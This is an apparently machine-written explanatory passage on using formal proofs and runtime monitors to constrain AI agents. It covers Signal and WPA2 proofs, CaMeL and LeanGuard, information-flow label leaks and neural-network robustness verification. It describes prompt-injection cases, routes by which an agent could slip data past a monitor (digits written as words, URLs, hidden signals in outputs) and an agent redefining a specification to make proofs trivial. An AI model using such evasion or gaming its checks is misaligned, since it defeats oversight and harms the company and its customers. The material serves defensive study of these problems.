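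Reusing tests is a good way around the shortage of specifications. Dodds is probably right that mathematicians wouldn't know what to prove about a whole browser. But everyone agrees that a browser shouldn't crash when it opens a file, and developers have already written tests for this.

However, not crashing is a weak property. A parser would satisfy the theorem even if it rejected every file, or read the German amount "1.200,00" as 1.20 euros instead of 1,200. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bug" for a flaw that makes software break the implicit rules of how it should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A no-crash proof therefore misses them, as fuzzing does.

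Anthropic and Theorem could prove more where a written standard existed. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published description of the zlib format, and such a proof does cover wrong output.

Each theorem also covers only one test program, and the refund software may call the same library's functions in an order that the test never uses. The theorem is about a program compiled for RISC-V, but the company's server probably has an x86 or Arm chip, so it runs different instructions compiled from the same source code. The server still benefits from every bug fix the project made in that source.

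In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents what he believes is the first published proof that covers an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to finish. He says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, though far more computers use it.

### Cryptography

Specifications are easier to find in cryptography. Standards bodies publish each algorithm in full, so engineers can try to prove that their code gives the same output as the standard for every input. Such a proof is useful because production code looks very different from the standard. It contains bit manipulation, carefully shaped loops and processor-specific instructions, and a single arithmetic mistake can undermine a sound design, according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*. In May 2026 Apple published proofs for its versions of two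 algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Reinhardt counts 50,000 proof steps for a library that runs on 2.5 billion active devices.

Proving that code matches a standard doesn't show that a conversation stays private. Privacy also depends on the protocol, which determines who sends what to whom and when the keys change. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs about the protocol of the messaging app Signal and the code that implements it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe the properties that their agents proved:

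- Handshake secrecy. Outsiders can't learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- Authentication. Each person is talking to the person they think they are.
- Forward secrecy. Someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security. After a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the keys have changed.

Any such proof needs a description of the attacker. In a symbolic proof, messages are formal expressions and the attacker can apply only the rules on a fixed list, such as:

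from enc(m, k) and k, derive m

Cryptography is assumed to be perfect, so no rule lets someone who has the encrypted message enc(m, k) but not the key k learn anything from it. This method works well for finding flaws in a protocol's logic, such as one that allows a harmful replay of an old message, but it can't reveal a weakness in the cipher.

In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker can be any program that finishes in a realistic time. The theorem is that any attacker that could break the protocol could also break one of the cryptographic algorithms it uses, so the protocol is secure if those algorithms are.

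EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the Signal project used computational proofs to cover attackers with ordinary computers, and a symbolic proof to cover the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer. Signal adopted its present handshake because of quantum computers, so the guarantee that motivated the design depends on the symbolic proof, which is the more idealised kind.

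*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* describes how researchers verified the compiled Arm code of a small command-line program they had written and linked with libsignal, the library that implements Signal's protocol. The program sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The proof does not cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, or side channels such as timing.

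Key generation is a serious omission, because secrecy depends on keys that nobody can guess. In 2008 developers discovered that a faulty change to Debian, a version of Linux, had limited it to about 32,000 different keys of each type and size. An attacker could try them all, even if the protocol had been proved secure.

Nasrabadi (2025) had already presented a framework for verifying a protocol's machine code. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only to be the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

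AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof in four weeks. The proofs revealed no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they covered. According to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents then flagged about one percent of the codebase for a closer look.

Lean's kernel checks the six million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them, but people do need to read the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proofs depend on. Those lines are 250 times shorter than the proofs, but three times as long as the whole seL4 kernel.

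### Software that trains and serves models

Software that trains and runs AI models has received less of this attention. In a June 2026 study published by RAND, an American research organisation, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed 23 experts on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure it. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a facility design to protect trained models against the most capable state attackers. The design divides the facility into strict partitions, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and relies on formally verified protocols for traffic between partitions.

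This applies proof where it is most feasible. The serving software and its large graphics-chip drivers can stay unverified, because an error inside a partition can't send the model's weights out unless a crossing lets them through. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. An error inside a partition could still give customers wrong answers.

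The answers have to leave the facility, and a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in them. Proving that this never happens would be as hard as proving that the refund agent's emails carry no hidden signal. A limit on the volume of data that leaves is much easier to prove. If the weights take up a terabyte and the crossing lets out at most a gigabyte a day, smuggling them out in full would take about a thousand days.

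For training software, one can prove that the mathematics is right. A model learns by repeatedly estimating how to change its parameters θ in order to reduce its average error L(θ). In 2017 Selsam, Liang and Dill built Certigrad, a training system in Lean, and proved that its estimate g is correct on average:

E[g(θ)] = ∇L(θ)

Here E means the average over the random choices made in training, and ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so training moves θ the opposite way. A missing term in the code would violate this equation without causing a crash, and the only symptom may be a model that learns badly. But the proof assumes that numbers are exact and that an unverified library for matrix arithmetic is correct, so it doesn't cover the rounding problems described earlier. It also doesn't restrict what the model learns, since the error L can measure the wrong thing.

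The software that turns a model into an agent may benefit soonest from formal verification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent. He had a model formalise, mostly in Lean, the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which simultaneous steps finish. A race condition in the refund software could let two copies of the agent pay the same refund.

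Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Cherny's post doesn't show that verification now takes only one prompt, though some people who responded to it read it that way.

### Correct proofs and broken systems

Fonseca and colleagues' study of verified distributed systems suggests where to look when verified software fails. Of the 16 bugs, 11 were in the unverified layer between the proved code and the rest of the machine, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. The proofs kept bugs out of the protocols, but servers still crashed and clients still got wrong answers.

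WPA2, the long-time security standard for Wi-Fi, failed because of something its proof never described. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop replies with a random number of its own, and both sides compute a session key from the two numbers and a shared secret.
3. The access point tells the laptop to install the key.
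4. The laptop confirms.

In 2005, researchers published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side knows who it is talking to. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on it that violated neither property.

If message 4 gets lost, the access point sends message 3 again. Many devices then installed the same key a second time, which reset their packet counter. The laptop encrypts a packet p by combining it bit by bit with a stream s, which it computes from the key and the counter. After a reset it uses the same s again. If ⊕ stands for this combination, in which anything combined with itself cancels out, two encrypted packets c₁ and c₂ satisfy

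c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ s) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

The stream has disappeared, so an attacker who can guess p₁, perhaps because it is a routine message, can work out p₂. The attacker only has to block message 4 to trigger the reset.

The key stayed secret, as the theorem required. But the 2005 model didn't describe when a device installs a key, so no proof about that model could rule out installing it twice. A specification with the extra condition "no device ever uses the same key and counter for two different packets" would have exposed the flaw. That condition is an ordinary safety property, easy to state once someone has thought of it.

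Customers may also misunderstand how much of a product a company has verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five new vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography, along with a paper called *Verification Theatre*. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith. Cryspen replied a week later with an essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification. Regardless of who was right about the conduct, a customer who took "verified" to mean "free of vulnerabilities" would have been wrong.

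### Reviewing the specification

When a proof took 20 person-years, the people writing it had time to notice mistakes in the statement they were proving. An AI agent can now finish a proof before anyone has thought hard about the statement, so Tolmach and Klaus see the bottleneck moving to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. But the checker can't detect when a well-formed specification describes the wrong property.

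The risk is greatest when the same AI model writes both the definitions and the proofs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to write the theorem statements and key definitions as well as the proofs. An agent stuck on a hard proof could make it easy by changing a definition. If it redefined "approved" so that every refund counted as approved, P ⊆ A would be trivially true.

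Succinct therefore told the models never to change definitions or theorem statements without explicit instructions, but a model can disobey. AlphaProof Code accepts a proof only after Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification, so an agent gains nothing by altering its own copy. The refund company could do the same by keeping the approved specification where the agents can't write to it.

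Locking a specification doesn't help if it was wrong to begin with. Suppose the payment software stores amounts in euros, but an AI agent writes the limit in cents:

if the software has paid r and amount(r) > 50,000, then r has an approval

The proof succeeds, but it covers only refunds above 50,000 euros. A tired reviewer could easily miss the error, because the intended threshold of 500 euros is 50,000 cents.

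Sanity theorems can catch such mistakes. These are small statements that should obviously be true if the specification means what its author thinks. The company could ask for proofs of two:

- Paying 501 euros without an approval violates the specification.
- There is a run that satisfies every assumption of the proof and in which the software pays an approved refund of 501 euros.

With the limit in cents, the statement about the unapproved payment is false, and the failed proof reveals the error. The statement about the approved payment guards against contradictory assumptions, which no run could satisfy and which would let a proof succeed for any software. The same statement also exposes software that meets the approval rule by refusing every large refund.

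Engineers can also test a theorem by breaking the software on purpose. If an engineer deletes the line in "pay" that looks for an approval, the proof should fail. If it still succeeds, the theorem doesn't depend on the approval check. The Signal researchers did something similar when they restored two historical bugs in test versions of the program. EconoTimes reports that machine-checked proofs then showed that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

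This is good evidence that the specification can catch bugs. But the researchers knew about both bugs beforehand, and a more demanding test would let outsiders choose what to break. Trying to add a bug can also reveal a gap in the formal model. Someone who had tried to add a repeated key installation to the 2005 model of WPA2 would have found no way to express it.

The formal model needs checking against the real software. Tolmach and Klaus suggest using such models as references for fuzzing. The refund company could run the model and the payment software through the same random sequence of approvals, payments and crashes, then compare the results. A difference would mean either a bug in the software or a mistake in the model. The test runs the whole program, so it could also find errors in the kind of connecting layer where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs.

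Verification claims are easier to review when the trusted base is small and written down. The Ethereum Foundation lists the trusted base for its proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes the description of the RISC-V processor, the tools that translate that description and SP1's own rules into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms or hypotheses behind them. A reviewer can go through these items one by one, which is much harder when a system is only described as "verified".

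Verifying the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, because a compiler mistake would show up in the code under study. Leip gives this as a main reason for working with compiled code. But the proof then depends on a detailed description of the processor, which can also be wrong. Verifying xv6 uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel, one in the formal description of RISC-V, and one in the tool that translates that description into Lean.

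People will probably find the errors in a processor description over time, because many projects use the same one and each new proof tests it. Nobody outside the refund company will use its definition of an approved refund, so the company's own reviewers should spend most of their time checking that definition.

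## Can limits on an agent's actions be enforced with proof?

Verified software can keep the refund agent inside its own compartment, but the agent still has to pay refunds and write to customers. The small check that enforces the approval rule already limits one of those actions, whatever the language model requests. In 2026 several research groups extended this approach from single rules to entire sets of rules.

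Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, put a monitor written in Lean between a model and its tools. For each proposed call, the monitor gathers facts from the company's database and a log of earlier calls, then applies this test:

allow ⇔ some permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no rule hits an error

Because of the condition on errors, a missing fact blocks the call. Text in a document never counts as a fact, so a hidden line in an invoice saying "the supervisor has approved this" has no effect on the decision. The researchers proved that the code's decision matches the formal meaning of the rules for every policy and every history, so nobody has to construct a new proof while the agent is working.

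In tests on simulated customer-service tasks, five Qwen models carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids without the monitor, and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the monitor only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also returned the rule the call broke and a hint. The second drop could be due to chance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking forbidden calls raised task success on one benchmark.

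How much a monitor reduces the agent's success on legitimate tasks depends mostly on what the rules permit. In a second test, attackers tried to make the agent misbehave, and the monitor let the agent read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changes.

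### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Some limits are beyond any monitor of this kind, even a perfectly verified one. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a system's steps and halt it just before a violation. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The monitor observes one run, so it can't enforce a condition that depends on comparing runs.
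- It can't rely on the future. If the steps so far would be unacceptable as a complete run, it has to halt, because the run might end there.
- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it would never act.

A halting monitor therefore can't ensure that every customer eventually gets an answer. It can protect secrecy only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on outside messages described earlier. Schneider's example of such a monitor has two states. It starts in one that permits everything and moves to the other when the program reads a file, after which it allows no messages.

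Letting the agent try something else after a refusal, as LeanGuard does, doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable properties. A monitor also can't enforce every safety property. "Every customer gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property because of its deadline, but halting the agent doesn't prevent the deadline from being missed. A monitor can enforce the stop button's deadline because the expiring permits turn it into a ban on starting actions.

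Since blocking more actions never violates a safety property, the company can run several monitors together and keep the guarantee of each.

### Monitors that delay or alter actions

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold back an action or insert its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed such monitors, which they call edit automata, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005).

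Suppose the company requires a ledger entry for every payment, and the agent pays first and writes the entry afterwards. The run breaks the rule after the payment and satisfies it again after the entry, so the rule isn't a safety property. A halting monitor would have to stop the agent at the payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment, report to the agent that it went through, and release both the payment and the entry only once the agent writes the entry.

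Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for any property that meets three conditions. Doing nothing must be acceptable, a program must be able to decide whether a finite run is acceptable, and an infinite run must be acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable. This covers every safety property that a halting monitor can enforce and some liveness properties, such as "an agent that does anything must eventually run an audit".

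The technique fails when the agent needs a real response from outside the company. If the ledger entry has to include the bank's transaction number, the monitor must send the payment to get the number, and then can't take the payment back. Emails to customers have the same problem. An edit automaton is therefore most useful for work inside the company's own systems, where the company can postpone effects.

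### Shields for learned controllers

A monitor that only checks whether the next step breaks a rule may allow a step that makes a later violation unavoidable. Engineers who use neural networks to control vehicles and robots deal with this by computing a shield in advance.

Take a car that is d squares from a stop line and moves v squares per turn. Before each move, the network may raise v by one, keep it or lower it by one. The car must never cross the line. The shield's designer computes a set W of states as follows:

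1. Put every state in which the car hasn't crossed the line into W.
2. Remove any state from which every available action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more drops out.

In this example, W ends up containing the states with

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

which is the distance the car covers while braking as hard as it can. Suppose d = 9 and v = 3. If the network accelerates, the car moves four squares and reaches d = 5 with v = 4. It is still short of the line, but it now needs six squares to stop. The shield blocks the acceleration. It allows the network to keep its speed, which leads to d = 6 and v = 3, where stopping takes three squares.

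Every state in W has at least one action that stays in W, so the shield always has an action to permit. This makes "the state is in W" an invariant, whatever the network proposes. When pedestrians are present, "could lead" has to cover every movement the world model allows them. If a pedestrian moves faster than the model allows, the proof no longer applies.

A car's shield must account for delays in sensor data, because the car may have moved since the last reading. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extended shields to handle delayed observations and tested shields in driving simulators. He also built probabilistic shields, which limit the risk of a collision but don't rule one out.

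The refund company could use the same idea for a budget. If it can pay out at most 10,000 euros a day and has promised 4,000 for this evening, a shield would block a refund of 7,000 at noon. That refund breaks no rule by itself, but it would force the company to break either the limit or the promise later. A few numbers are enough to describe the state of the budget, but nobody could list the states of a conversation with a customer in this way.

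### Asking a solver about every request

Rules can also be wrong before any agent runs. Cedar, the AWS permission language mentioned earlier, is simple enough to turn each set of rules into a logical formula. A solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. When someone changes the rules, the company can ask whether there is a request q for which

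new rules allow q, and old rules do not

Suppose a manager adds a rule that lets gold customers receive refunds of up to 2,000 euros, but forgets to require approval. The solver would return a request that the new rules allow and the old ones refused, such as "501 euros, gold customer, no approval". If it finds none, the new rules allow nothing that the old ones refused, for any amount and any customer. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), an analyser called Zelkova uses this kind of solver on cloud permissions.

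A proof can apply only to the rules as written. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates an agent's instructions into rules in Cedar, a policy language. Software checks the rules against the definitions of the agent's tools, but another language model judges whether they have the intended meaning.

Checking requests one at a time also misses problems with permissions that get used up. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to refunds. A company permits one refund to Bob and one to Alice, in that order, and the software uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens Bob's permission to "Bob or Alice", a refund to Alice uses it up, and a later refund to Bob fails, although both would have gone through before. Alice can also get two refunds, which the original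 permissions didn't allow.

The system uses Lean to check whether a change preserves every sequence of calls that used to work. In a set of 51 changes, it certified all 21 harmless ones and none of the 30 harmful ones. But preserving old sequences doesn't guarantee that a change is safe. For example, raising a limit from one payment to two preserves them all but allows an extra payment.

### CaMeL and tracking where data came from

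None of this stops an agent from making a permitted call with bad data. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an invoice. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, defends against this by separating the model that plans from the model that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, which would work like this for the refund agent:

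1. A planning model receives only the employee's request, such as "refund the order in this email and confirm to the customer". It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks those labels. For example, it can refuse to send text to someone who isn't among its permitted readers.

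A malicious email can make the second model return the wrong order number, but it can't add a payment to a program that the planning model has already written.

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, with attacks planted in the data. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. When Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49.

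Two further tests help explain why agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL with GPT-5.2 succeeded in 32 of 48 runs of the banking tasks with its policies off and 18 with them on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) kept the policies off and used a benchmark of industrial tasks for teams of agents. Planning before reading lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models will probably continue to reduce this loss, but they won't help with a task that requires exactly what the policy forbids, such as paying an account number found in an untrusted file.

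Writing the plan first also makes it possible to analyse the whole program before it runs. Schneider's limit doesn't apply to this analysis, because it covers only monitors that watch a run. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's programs this way, so they can prove liveness properties such as "every incident ticket the agent opens gets resolved or escalated". Their tool caught all seven unsafe plans they constructed, while a simplified version of CaMeL's own checks caught one.

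### Leaks through the labels

CaMeL came without a proof that its labels catch every flow of information, and Garby and colleagues found that they miss some. Their example also works with a card number. A program sets two variables, a and b, to true. If the card's last digit is even, the program sets b to false. If b is still true, it sets a to false. If a is still true, it sends an email.

When the digit is even, b becomes false and gets a secret label. The step that would change a never runs, so a stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. When the digit is odd, no email goes out. An outsider learns whether the digit is even, although no secret label ever reached the email.

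Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that avoids such leaks. They proved in Lean that secret inputs can't affect public results, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run. An agent in this language completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. The planner can mark some untrusted data as acceptable before the agent reads any of it, which allows tasks that a strict policy would forbid.

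Across three models, the agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked it to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The refund agent would face the same problem with a convincing forged invoice, because the user did ask it to act on the invoice.

Coding agents are harder to track because one command can start a script that reads and sends files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system. If a script reads a secret file and then writes another, the monitor labels the second file secret too, even if the script copied nothing. The monitor commits the changes only if the policy permits them.

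The monitor blocked every attack in two benchmarks where it could trace every action, but it also wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The researchers exclude attacks through untraced databases and background programs, as well as attacks that only someone who understood the task would recognise as harmful. The proofs also depend on the tracing software interpreting each command correctly.

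### Requirement 2: card numbers and confidential replies

The mail gateway described earlier blocks messages that contain a card number's digits, but the agent could get around it by writing the digits as words. Tracking data by its origin prevents this. The payment software labels the number secret when it reads the card record, every value computed from the number inherits the label, and the gateway blocks labelled values however they are written.

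This becomes impractical once the language model has read the card number, since anything it writes afterwards might depend on it. A strict rule would label every later reply secret, so the agent could no longer answer customers. It is better to give the model a placeholder, such as CARD_1, so that it never receives the real number and can't disclose it. Only the payment software can replace the placeholder with the number. But a customer may type a card number into an email, which would arrive without a label marking the number secret.

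Card numbers are still an easy case, because they are exact strings that mostly come from one place. Suppose the company also wants its replies not to disclose anything confidential, and a customer asks why a refund is late. "Our fraud team is looking at your account" reveals an investigation without copying any record. "We need a few more days" may reveal it too, if customers have worked out that only fraud checks take that long. Label tracking could stop both replies by blocking everything from a model that has read the fraud file, but that would also block harmless replies. Distinguishing harmless replies from revealing ones depends on what the customer would understand from them.

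Monitors for tool calls do not address harmful replies. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into such monitors, excludes rules about what an agent may say. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks whose harm lay in the reply itself succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with their monitor, compared with 41.0% without it.

### A classifier inside the monitor

The company could train a second neural network to estimate whether a reply discloses anything confidential, and have the gateway send only replies that pass. Engineers could then prove this about every message m:

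the gateway sends m ⇒ the classifier rated m harmless

But the company wanted to know that m *is* harmless, which would require a proof that the classifier never makes a mistake. Suppose it misses one disclosure in a hundred, and an attacker gets the agent to try 300 different wordings. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, whereas a verified rule would refuse all 300.

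*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested learned checkers on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Checkers with narrow instructions missed kinds of attack that the instructions didn't cover, and broader instructions made them block legitimate work. An attack that altered the pixels of the screen evaded even the strictest version.

A classifier does less damage if it can only refuse actions. The approval rule, for example, still holds when a classifier blocks some approved payments by mistake. The guarantee is lost when the classifier supplies a fact that *permits* an action. If a model reads an approver's message, "fine, once you've checked the amount", and records an approval, the software pays and P ⊆ A remains true, even though the approver's condition may not have been met. Sankar and colleagues found this problem in their own tests, where a language model stood in for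 the screen on which customers confirm a change. The model produced some wrong confirmations, and the verified monitor accepted them.

*NOMOS* notes that an earlier system, VeriGuard, proves its policy code correct but has a language model fill in the code's inputs at each check. This reliance on a language model is easy to overlook in a product described as verified.

### Every route and every label

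All of these guarantees depend on every call that matters passing through the monitor (complete mediation) and on the facts given to the monitor matching reality (correct labels). Sankar and colleagues state both conditions for their theorem.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) implements complete mediation with a monitor that runs as a separate process and is the only connection between the model and the server that provides the tools. Whether another connection exists depends on how the company sets up its network. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find. For instance, an agent allowed only to read web pages can still send out data by putting it in the address of a page it requests. Sankar and colleagues block tools whose effects they can't model, such as general shell commands.

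The engineers who control the network and the bank credentials have to judge whether the list of routes is complete. Someone who didn't build the system should then try to bypass it, for example by paying a refund with the agent's credentials from another machine.

Labels can be wrong even if the software tracks them perfectly. In Agenra, a tool that removes private fields from a report can mark its output public because the application's developers have declared that it removes those fields. If the refund company later adds a column for staff notes and nobody updates the tool, the notes go out with a public label even though the theorem still holds. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats a correct record of where data came from as a prerequisite for rules about an agent's past actions.

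Labels can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database containing a planted instruction and passed the result to a coordinator, which put it into a request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted data through a separate channel that keeps its labels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the new channel.

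The people who own the data have to choose its labels, because an engineer may not know that a staff note is confidential or that a supplier can edit an address field. At the refund company, the payments team would label the card records and the fraud team would label its own files. Both teams would need to review the labels whenever someone adds a data source, a tool or another agent.

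## What can be proved about the neural network itself?

A monitor can block an unapproved refund whatever the language model requests, but it can't check whether the model read the invoice correctly. If a smudge on a scan makes the agent read 180 euros as 480, the refund is still below the approval limit, so it breaks no approval rule. Requirement 5, that slight changes to an invoice image do not change the amount the agent reads, is a claim about the neural network itself.

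Once training has finished, a network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can try to prove things about it. The property they study most is local robustness. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let c(x) be the class that the network assigns to it, such as "this digit is a 1". The network is robust at x with radius ε if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, c(x′) = c(x)

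The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 2/255, each pixel may independently become brighter or darker by up to two of the 256 brightness levels.

A network can be robust at x and still be wrong about x. For example, a network that reads every digit as an 8 is perfectly robust. A robustness proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one image. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will meet in use, so engineers verify small regions around the images in their dataset instead. New invoices will mostly lie outside those regions, and the company would have to run the verifier again on each one.

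### Exact search

Many networks are built from neurons that compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If we knew which neurons were on, meaning that their sum was positive, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method, could quickly find a counterexample or show that there is none. But a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible on-off patterns.

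Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, avoids trying most of these patterns. It writes the network as a set of linear equations and at first ignores the ReLUs. After finding values that satisfy the equations, it looks for a neuron whose output isn't the ReLU of its sum and adjusts the values to repair it. It splits the problem only when a neuron keeps needing repair, creating one case with the neuron on and one with it off. If every case is impossible, the property holds.

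Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by showing that a verifier could solve a famously hard puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. With one such neuron per clause, their sum is 0 exactly when every clause is true. To stop the verifier from choosing fractions, one adds the quantity a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a, which is 0 if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Asking whether the network can output 0 is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

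No known method solves every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. (This is a limit on speed, unlike the undecidability theorems in the next section.) But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables in 2026, and four tools solved them all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

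### Bound propagation

A faster approach is to compute bounds on each neuron, layer by layer, that hold for every permitted input. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x1 in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [−0.1, 0.1]:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
y = h1 − h2 + 0.3

We want to prove that y is always positive. Both sums lie in [0.8, 1.2], so h1 and h2 do too. The smallest value of h1 minus the largest value of h2 is −0.4, and the largest value of h1 minus the smallest value of h2 is 0.4. This puts y in [−0.1, 0.7], which doesn't prove the property because the interval includes negative values.

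The trouble is that intervals discard the connection between h1 and h2. For y to reach −0.1, h1 would have to be 0.8, which requires x1 = 0.9, while h2 would have to be 1.2, which requires x1 = 1.1. To avoid this, we can keep the formulas. Both sums are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and

y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2·x2

This lies in [0.1, 0.5], so y is always positive.

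It gets harder when a sum can be either positive or negative, because the ReLU then has a kink. Suppose x1 lies in [0, 1] and x2 in [−0.14, 0.14]. The tool now has to enclose each ReLU between straight lines, and even the best lines show only that y is at least −0.07. In fact y never falls below 0.02, so this is a false alarm. One split settles it:

- If x1 + x2 is negative, h2 is 0. Since h1 is never negative, y is at least 0.3.
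- Otherwise, h2 is x1 + x2. Since h1 is at least x1 − x2, y is at least 0.3 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.02.

Combining bounds with splits in this way is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, does this on a graphics chip and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that loose bounds can lead to "stupid mistakes" but finds the approach works well in practice.

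### ACAS Xu

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

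These networks suit formal proof because their inputs are physical quantities. One property the system's engineers wrote down is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They could define that situation as ranges for the five measurements, without describing what an aircraft looks like, and a proof covers every encounter in those ranges.

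In 2017 some of these proofs took days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition had 186 questions about the 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered them all, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN finished many of the proofs in about two seconds.

Each proof covers a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move and what the network advises next. Another set of problems in the competition comes closer to covering these factors. These problems combine small networks with descriptions of the systems they control, and the tools try to prove or refute that a set of safe states is an invariant, like the set W for the car earlier. The best tools proved this for six of the 12 problems and refuted it for the other six, but the systems had at most six state variables.

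### How large a network can be

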